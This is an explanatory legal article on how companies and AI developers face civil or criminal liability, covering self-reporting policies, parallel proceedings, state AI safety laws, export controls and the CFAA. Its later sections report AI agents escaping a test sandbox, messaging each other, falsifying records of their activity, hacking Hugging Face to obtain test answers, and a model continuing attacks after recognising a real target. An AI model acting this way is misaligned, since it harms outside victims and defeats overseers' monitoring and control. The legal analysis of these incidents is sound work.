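The decision is based on an interpretation of the statute rather than on Trump's 2025 order. Under the order's referral factors, many of these mechanics would be reasonable candidates for prosecution, because they had specialised knowledge, made money from the work and knew the modified trucks would pollute more. The statute has not changed, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so an administration that took office in 2029 could prosecute tampering that happened in 2026. Defendants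 would argue, with some force, that the government had told them tampering was not a crime.

### Credit for coming forward

A company can influence the choice between a civil and a criminal case by reporting its own misconduct. The Justice Department's Criminal Division revised its policy on self-reporting in May 2025, and in March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for almost all corporate crimes except antitrust violations.

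| What the company does | What it can normally expect |
|---|---|
| Reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | No charges, but it gives up its profits from the crime and compensates victims |
| Does the same, but reports too late to count as voluntary, or has aggravating circumstances | An agreement not to prosecute, usually without an outside monitor, and a fine up to 75% below the bottom of the guideline range |
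| Does not report, but cooperates and fixes the problem | A fine up to 50% below the guideline range, with charges possible |

A report counts as voluntary only if it reaches the department before the company faces an imminent threat of discovery. Aggravating circumstances include widespread or especially harmful misconduct and a recent conviction for similar misconduct. Cooperation means handing over the facts about everyone involved, including executives. The discounts are worth more in fraud cases than in pollution cases, because the federal sentencing guidelines have no formula for a company's fine for most environmental crimes.

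Prosecutors also ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough money and authority, and works in practice. Since September 2024 they have also asked how a company manages the risks of any artificial intelligence it uses. If the plating company's handbook forbids false reports but its compliance officer cannot see the repair log, the programme does little in practice. A good programme can persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, or to drop a demand for an outside monitor.

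The EPA has a separate policy for companies that audit themselves. If a company reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it and corrects it promptly, usually within 60 days, the agency can waive most or all of the punitive part of the civil penalty and will normally not recommend prosecuting the company. But the policy excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. The factory's permit requires quarterly samples, so the manager could not have qualified by reporting March's zinc results honestly. An honest report would still have helped, because it would not have created evidence of deception, which matters more to a prosecutor than whether the policy applies.

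These policies reward the company, but the person who decides whether to report may be the one who committed the crime. The manager who entered the false figure gains nothing if the company avoids charges by identifying that manager to prosecutors. The incentive therefore works only if someone else with authority, such as a director or compliance officer, finds out.

### Civil and criminal cases at the same time

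Officials don't always have to choose. The government can run civil and criminal cases over the same conduct at once, which lawyers call parallel proceedings. This is lawful, but it raises a question of fairness because civil investigators can demand answers that a criminal suspect could refuse to give.

The Supreme Court considered overlapping civil and criminal cases in *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The FDA had sued to seize products made by Detroit Vital Foods and sent the company written questions. Before the company answered, the agency gave notice that it was considering a criminal case. The judge refused the company's request to postpone the questions, and its vice president, Alfred Feldten, answered them. A jury later convicted him and the company's president, Lelord Kordel, of misbranding. An appeals court overturned the convictions, finding that the government had forced Feldten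 to choose between losing the civil case and helping the prosecution. The Supreme Court reinstated them, reasoning that Feldten could have claimed his own privilege against self-incrimination but hadn't.

The justices added that the result might differ if the government had sued solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, or had not told the defendant it was considering one. In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), the Ninth Circuit had to decide how much officials must reveal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was investigating accounting fraud at FLIR Systems, an Oregon maker of infrared cameras. Federal prosecutors opened their own investigation but kept it confidential while the SEC gathered testimony. SEC staff asked court reporters not to mention the prosecutor in front of defence lawyers.

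The trial judge dismissed the criminal charges because of this secrecy, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated them. The SEC had begun a genuine civil investigation, and its standard form warned witnesses that prosecutors might see their testimony and that they could refuse to answer. When a defence lawyer asked whether prosecutors were involved, the staff declined to say and suggested asking the prosecutors. The court held that this silence was lawful, but a false answer might have ended the prosecution. In 2005 a federal judge in Alabama excluded testimony that Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, had given the SEC, because prosecutors had influenced where the SEC questioned him and which subjects it raised, without his knowledge.

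Civil investigators can therefore give prosecutors their inspection reports, laboratory samples and interview transcripts if the investigators have a real civil purpose and do not mislead anyone. Prosecutors can share less in return because grand jury evidence is secret. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, even the Justice Department's own civil lawyers have needed a court order to see it.

A company cannot withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it. In 1906 the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination protects only people, partly because the government could hardly enforce the law against corporations if they could withhold their records. A manager who holds the company's documents must also hand them over, even if they incriminate the manager. The Court confirmed this in 1988, but added that prosecutors may not tell the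 jury that the manager produced them.

The plating factory's manager does have the privilege, but using it can hurt the manager in a civil case. Suppose the EPA's lawyers question the manager under oath in July and ask, "Did you read the laboratory's email in March?" If the manager says yes, prosecutors can use the answer to prove a knowing violation. A false denial would be perjury. If the manager refuses to answer, a criminal jury may not hold the silence against the manager, but a civil court may, under a 1976 Supreme Court decision.

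Managers in this position usually ask the judge for a stay, which would pause the civil case until the criminal one ends. The Constitution does not normally require one, so judges weigh the manager's difficulty against the harm that delay would cause the government, the public and the court. They are more willing to grant a stay after an indictment than during an investigation, and less willing if the pollution is continuing. Prosecutors sometimes want a stay too, because the rules for civil cases would let the manager question government witnesses long before the criminal trial.

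The company's interests may then diverge from the manager's. The company has to answer the EPA's questions, and under *Kordel* it must find someone who can answer them without incriminating themselves. It also earns credit for cooperating if it gives prosecutors the March email. The manager is often better off saying nothing, so the two will normally need separate lawyers.

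## What happens when an AI company breaks an AI law, a permit or an export rule?

An AI company has to follow many of the same laws as the plating factory, along with a few new laws for AI developers, which carry civil penalties but no prison sentences. Its managers therefore risk prison for smuggling chips or knowingly running a power plant without a permit, but not for skipping a safety test they had promised to run, unless they lie about it.

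| Law | Main duties | Largest civil penalty | Criminal penalty | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | None | None stated, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a registration filing | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | The same |
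| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document and test models, manage their risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Intent or negligence |
| US export controls | Get a licence before exporting restricted goods, software or technology | $300,000 before inflation adjustment, or twice the value of the deal if higher | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | None for civil penalties, willfulness for crimes |
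| Clean Air Act | Get a permit before building or running a major source of pollution | $124,426 a day | 5 years in prison | None for civil penalties, knowledge for crimes |

### The state laws on AI safety

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack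 by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

SB 53 doesn't mention a developer's state of mind, so a large developer that fails to follow its own plan appears to owe a penalty whatever the reason. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but careless falsehood therefore still breaks the law. The ban also covers smaller developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

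New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to register with the state's financial regulator. Failing to register, or to correct false information in the filing, costs $1,000 a day. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Act, unlike SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers.

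These penalties are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large". For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million, while California's would still be $1 million per violation. California legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis of SB 53. New York legislators originally proposed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

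California also considered a criminal penalty. An early version of an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047* (2024), would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, similar to the rule for the plating factory's discharge reports. Legislators removed the perjury provision, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. SB 53 does not require an officer to sign anything.

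One reason for the lighter approach is that legislators mainly wanted information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks, in which companies choose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. Companies would probably write vaguer reports if they risked prosecution for every admission. Ziosi adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York.

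### The first public allegation under SB 53

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety plan. The plan called for safeguards to keep models at that level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. If that is true, OpenAI failed to follow its own plan, which has been a violation of California law since January.

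OpenAI replied that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the plan's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability, so it tested indirectly and concluded that the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release, rather than in the safety report published with the model.

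That last objection is hard to answer. SB 53 lets a developer change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and explains any material change within 30 days, so a company that finds its own rule too broad can rewrite it with little effort. If OpenAI had always understood the rule in the narrower way, earlier internal documents should show it.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has not announced a penalty over the model. Even if the office proved that OpenAI's managers knew the safeguards were required, SB 53 would allow only a civil penalty. That knowledge would matter a great deal, though, if anyone had also lied to investors or a federal agency.

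### Incidents that a developer may not have to report

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the intrusion, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that leaving such incidents out had been a mistake.

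Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category may have applied, because some of the agents had falsified records of their own activity. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* objects that a developer cannot confidently judge when a risk has become materially higher. If a company decides in good faith that the risk has not reached that level, it will not file a report, and the state may never learn of the incident.

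The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. New York's 72 hours start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. LawAI wants California to require developers to maintain procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from willful blindness. State officials are preparing amendments under an order from the governor. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for a stronger version in August, although an expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

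Europe's rules look stricter but are also uncertain. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. LawAI explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules for the models inside them. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking a technology company fits only the property category, which seems to cover only physical objects.

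The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed does the same, but neither document binds the courts. It is unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses internally and has not put on the European market. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, during the incident.

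OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. It has not said whether it reported a June intrusion into an Australian government health portal.

This uncertainty affects fines as well as reports. The Commission can fine a model developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A developer that took legal advice and followed a narrow reading could argue that it was not negligent. That argument is weaker if the guidelines plainly cover the breach, because the Commission published its reading in advance.

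### Why California sued under older laws

The largest state action against an AI developer so far is the suit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November. His office had announced a subpoena to the company in late September, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community at large), but not SB 53.

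Some of the allegations closely resemble the duties in SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own safety policies and of misleading the public by promising that it tested models under close supervision. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the only remedy under SB 53 is a money penalty, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change how it works, which is the suit's main aim, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California's unfair competition law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could still use SB 53 in this case.

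OpenAI's spokesperson said the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Four days before that suit, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders but no money.

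In August, fifteen other attorneys general had warned OpenAI by letter that it might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to preserve its records on eleven subjects, among them staff complaints about safeguards, and threatened court sanctions if records disappeared (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a letter also affects any later criminal case, because an employee who deletes files after reading it will struggle to claim that the deletion was routine.

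Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without enough safeguards. A prosecutor would need stronger proof of that than Bonta needs in a civil suit, and would also have to find a criminal law that the conduct violated.

### One false sentence in a safety report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave other laws in force, so a breach that carries only a civil penalty under these Acts can still be part of a crime. The following invented example shows how this can happen.

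In its safety plan, a developer promises to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The test has 400 tasks. The night before a release, the server crashes after 120 of them. The next morning the company publishes a safety report stating that the model completed the full test and stayed below the danger threshold.

| Version | Civil consequences | Possible crimes |
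|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the crash | A penalty for not following the plan, and one for the statement if relying on it was unreasonable | None |
| The release manager knew and published anyway | Penalties for both | Perhaps false advertising in California, a misdemeanour |
| The company repeated the sentence to investors, knowing it was false | Penalties, and lawsuits from investors | Wire fraud and securities fraud, up to 20 years each |
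| The company repeated it to a federal agency, knowing it was false | Penalties, and triple damages if it affected a government payment | False statements, up to 5 years |

Suppose the crash also left the test's dashboard frozen on "complete", and the employee who wrote the report copied that result. The company probably has a defence for the statement, because the employee was honest and had a normal reason to trust the dashboard. If the results file had only 120 rows and nobody opened it, the statement was honest but arguably unreasonable. In both cases the company released the model without finishing a test it had promised to run, so it still appears to owe a penalty for breaking its plan.

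Suppose an engineer messaged the release manager to say that the test had stopped at task 120, and the manager replied "we'll rerun it next week" and published the report unchanged. The manager has lied, but publishing a lie on a website is not in itself a federal crime. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the statement and perhaps another $1 million for the missing test. A prosecutor could consider California's false advertising law, under which an untrue statement made to sell a service can be a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail. The defence would reply that a technical safety report is not an advertisement. That argument is reasonable if few customers read the report, but weaker if the sales team had sent it to them.

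A false filing with a state agency could be more serious than a false web page. New York's general criminal law makes it a misdemeanour to submit a document to a public office knowing that it contains false information, and a felony to do so intending to defraud the state. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, developers will send New York incident reports and registration forms. The Act provides only civil penalties for lying in them, but the general criminal law would still apply.

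The investor version depends on who knew the sentence was false. If the release manager wrote it into a slide and the chief executive read it to investors while the company was raising $2 billion, prosecutors could charge the manager and, through the manager, the company, even if the chief executive believed it. If the manager had nothing to do with the slide, the case would resemble that of the plating company whose compliance officer never saw the repair log, and it might fail because nobody who spoke to the investors knew the truth. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the sentence mattered to investors. The best evidence would be an email from an investor asking whether the weapons test had been finished.

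In the last version, a federal agency asks how the developer tested the model, and the release manager emails back that the full test was complete. If the answer was material, that lie breaks the federal false-statements law, even if the developer had volunteered for the agency's review. The company would have done better to reply that the test had stopped at task 120 and would run again next week, which would have admitted at most a civil violation.

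### Chips, software and models that cross borders

Export rules are different because the breach itself can be a felony. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, and since October 2022 its rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. An exporter that ships without a required licence can owe a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the exporter acted willfully, meaning that it knew the shipment was unlawful. President Trump's 2025 order discouraging regulatory prosecutions exempts national security law, so it probably does not protect exporters.

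Suppose an American company sells eight AI servers, worth $300,000 each, to a buyer in Malaysia who sends them on to China. If the seller checked the buyer carefully and was deceived, prosecutors have no criminal case, though the company might still owe a civil penalty of up to $4.8 million, twice the value of the sale. If the buyer has no data centre, pays through an unrelated company and asks the seller to remove the labels, a jury could conclude that the seller had guessed where the servers were going.

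Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy of this kind. In February 2015 the Commerce Department had restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology because it believed the university's supercomputers were simulating nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university for about six years under another institution's name. A few months after the restriction, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. The false name made willfulness easy to prove, as the false zinc figure would in the plating factory example.

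Chip smugglers leave similar evidence. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The scheme used false shipping papers, and warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting servers to China. The indictment alleges that they set up dummy servers to fool inspectors checking that the real ones were still in Southeast Asia. The charges did not name the company as a defendant. If the allegations are true, the dummy servers would help prosecutors prove knowledge, as Cadence's false customer name did.

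The government has also applied export controls to AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules covering the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce them. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system, even though a presidential order had recently disclaimed one.

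The withdrawal was a restriction, not a punishment. But if Anthropic had ignored it and kept the models available to foreign customers, the company could not have claimed ignorance of the rule, and its managers might have faced a felony charge. A direct government order removes most of the doubt about willfulness, much as the inspector's report removed most of the doubt that the factory manager knew about the leaking valve. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had no power to issue the order, but testing that argument by disobeying would have been risky.

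### The gas turbines at xAI's data centres

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It needed more electricity than the local grid could supply at first, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, had photographed 35 turbines from the air. The company had no air pollution permit for them.

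xAI's position was that it did not need one yet, because a local rule exempted portable equipment that stayed in one place for less than 364 days. The Shelby County Health Department accepted this, and in July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Lawyers for the civil rights organisation NAACP had already announced that they intended to sue. They argued that the turbines together were a major source of pollution, for which the federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction, and that a county cannot waive a federal requirement.

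The same dispute arose a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI subsidiary installed 27 turbines to power a second data centre. State regulators there also treated turbines on trailers as temporary and exempt. In January 2026 the EPA issued new standards for gas turbines and rejected the idea that portable ones are exempt from the permit rules. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines at the site in March. In April the NAACP sued xAI and the subsidiary in federal court over the turbines that had run without a permit.

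If the NAACP wins, the judge can order the company to comply and to pay a civil penalty of up to $124,426 a day. The maximum for 100 days would be $12.4 million, or about $336 million if the judge counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. xAI's belief that it was exempt would not be a defence, but the judge could consider its good faith when setting the amount.

Knowingly building a major source of pollution without the required permit is a felony. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

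1. The turbines could emit enough pollution to need a federal permit.
2. xAI or its subsidiary installed them without one.
3. Someone at the company knew the facts that made the permit necessary, such as the number of turbines and how much each could emit.

The company plainly knew how many turbines it had and that it held no permit for them, so the case would mostly concern the exemption. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about the Honolulu sewage managers, misunderstanding a permit rule is no defence. But no official had supported those managers, whereas xAI could call the Tennessee and Mississippi regulators as witnesses. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a company accused of discharging waste into a river should be allowed to show that the government's own regulations had misled it. This defence would be weaker for xAI, because the officials who reassured it worked for a county and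 a state, and the law it may have broken is federal.

The date matters too. Until January 2026 the company could point to regulators who agreed with it. After the EPA rejected the exemption, the company would find it harder to call further operation without a permit an honest mistake, especially if its lawyers had told managers about the new standards. Congress made notice an explicit requirement for some breaches of state pollution plans, where a knowing violation becomes a felony only if it continues for more than 30 days after the EPA formally notifies the violator.

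Even so, a prosecution looks unlikely on the public facts. The company ran its turbines openly, and its opponents accuse it of misreading the law, not of hiding anything. A prosecution would no longer look unlikely if investigators found that the company had understated to regulators how many turbines it was running or how much they emitted.

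## Could an AI developer be prosecuted for what its system does?

Prosecutors cannot charge a computer program. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so to bring a criminal case over the intrusion, prosecutors would have to show that someone who built or supervised the agents had a guilty mind. Florida officials have the same difficulty with ChatGPT, which they suspect helped a gunman plan a mass shooting. At xAI, by contrast, managers chose to install the turbines that the NAACP is suing over.

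### What the companies knew

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In its first account of the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left off the filters that stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks, to see the models' full ability. It had cut the test environment off from the internet, except for an internal service that the models used to install software. The models got out through that service, looked for the answers to their test and broke into Hugging Face to get them. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

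OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, according to Axios and the company's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags activity that responders trace to the agents | On-call staff, who decide that the test can continue |
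| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after agents overload the software service | The security team |
| 8 July | Staff finish rebuilding the service, and agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert leads to an investigation, and OpenAI discloses its role | The company as a whole |

Before restarting the tests, OpenAI's security team took precautions by blocking a route the agents had used and removing exposed passwords. But the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that agents had been passing messages to each other. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning during much of their training, but it did not use them during these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the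 agents got into Hugging Face. It admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in some cases as early as April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment had left the connection open, and Anthropic says neither company knew this until late July. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. One of the models, Opus 4.7, had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

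Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. According to Willison (2026), Google knew in July about similar incidents of its own but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google argued that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected that the target was real.

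### Who intended the intrusion?

A company that ordered its employees to do what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The offences most relevant to the intrusion differ mainly in the intent they require.

| Offence in section 1030 | What the defendant must do | Mental state towards the harm | Longest prison term, first offence |
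|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | None | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit or in some other cases |
| (a)(4) | Knowingly access a computer without authorisation and obtain something of value | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program or command that damages a computer | Intent to cause the damage | 10 years if the harm is serious enough |
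| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and damage it | Recklessness | 5 years if the harm is serious enough |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, causing damage and loss | None | 1 year |

Most of the physical elements are easy to prove. The Act protects practically every computer connected to the internet. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents took passwords and code. The Act defines damage as any impairment of a system or its data, which probably includes an outsider gaining full control of a server. Loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion.

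The mental state is much harder to prove. OpenAI's engineers intended their models to attack something, but they thought the targets were inside the test. Their mistake resembles that of the shipper in *International Minerals* who honestly believes a container of acid holds distilled water. Congress anticipated such cases in 1986, when it changed the access requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee said it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions rather than "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones".

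A prosecutor might look for intent in the agents themselves. One of them wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked password was "arguably unauthorized", and went ahead. If an employee had written that, it would have been excellent evidence against the company, because courts attribute employees' crimes to their employer. But no court has treated an AI agent as an employee for this purpose. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) explains that courts look for the intent of the human developers instead.

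Lawyers have paid most attention to section 1030(a)(5)(B), because it mentions recklessness. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a company could be reckless if it turned off the safeguards on a powerful hacking model and left the model connected to the outside. A prosecutor could use OpenAI's records, which show that staff saw agents reach the internet in May, other staff let a test continue in June, and the company restarted its tests without monitors in July. The defence would point to the isolated environment, the repairs and the previously unknown flaws.

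A jury might well find that reckless, but recklessness alone would not be enough for a conviction. In this offence, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. A student who deliberately logs in to a hospital's network with a stolen password, then accidentally crashes it by running a program he knows might be unstable, meets both requirements. An engineer who carelessly lets an agent escape meets at most the recklessness requirement. Cohen and colleagues quote the access requirement but do not explain how prosecutors would satisfy it.

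In an extreme case, willful blindness might substitute for knowledge. If a manager strongly suspected that agents were entering other companies' systems and ordered staff not to read the logs, a jury could treat the manager as knowing. A prosecutor could then argue that people intend what they know is practically certain to happen. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone there had that degree of knowledge before the intrusion. The warnings in May and June were about agents getting around OpenAI's own restrictions, which gave reason to suspect that they might attack outsiders but not knowledge that they would.

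OpenAI's position would have changed on 20 July, when it linked the intrusion to its agents. If managers had then let the same agents keep running, each further entry into Hugging Face would have looked like a choice. A civil case supports this view. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon told Perplexity to stop using customers' accounts this way, and sued when the visits continued. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that the judge granted a preliminary injunction and focused on the visits after Amazon had withdrawn permission, without asking whether a human had directed each one. The injunction is on hold while the Ninth Circuit considers an appeal.

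State law could also matter. California's computer crime statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" another person's computer to be accessed. That wording fits a developer better than the federal Act's does, but the developer must still have acted knowingly. California has also barred defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously, but only in civil cases.

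### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell who in November 1988 released a program designed to copy itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He wanted to show how weak security was and tried to make the program hard to notice. He underestimated how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and computers at universities, military sites and research laboratories slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

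The Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage. The judge had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress later rewrote the offence, creating separate crimes of intentional, reckless and other damage.

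Cohen and colleagues cite the Morris case because his program spread without further direction from him, much as OpenAI's agents acted without direction. The case shows that a person can be guilty of an intrusion without controlling each step of it. But Morris built and released his program to enter computers he had no right to use. He misjudged how much harm it would do, whereas OpenAI's engineers misjudged whether their agents would get out at all. A closer match would be a developer that let its agents loose on the internet to look for weak systems, expecting them to look around and leave.

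The same distinction explains *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal judge in Georgia let car owners sue over a remote software update that Porsche had sent on purpose and that they said had damaged their vehicles.

### An enforcement order and many inquiries

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Alston & Bird notes that the order creates no new claims and leaves the CFAA's scope as it was, so Cohen and colleagues overstate its effect when they warn that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

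The order's wording also fits people who use AI as a tool better than it fits a laboratory accident. One of its examples is employing agents to obtain data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

Most of the official inquiries since July are civil or political. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's investigation led to the civil suit that Bonta filed in November. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, subpoenaed the company too (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident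 notices* (Duball) also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

Private plaintiffs have asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI said the suit has no merit. The CFAA lets victims sue for their losses, but they too must show a violation, so they face the same argument about intent. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design.

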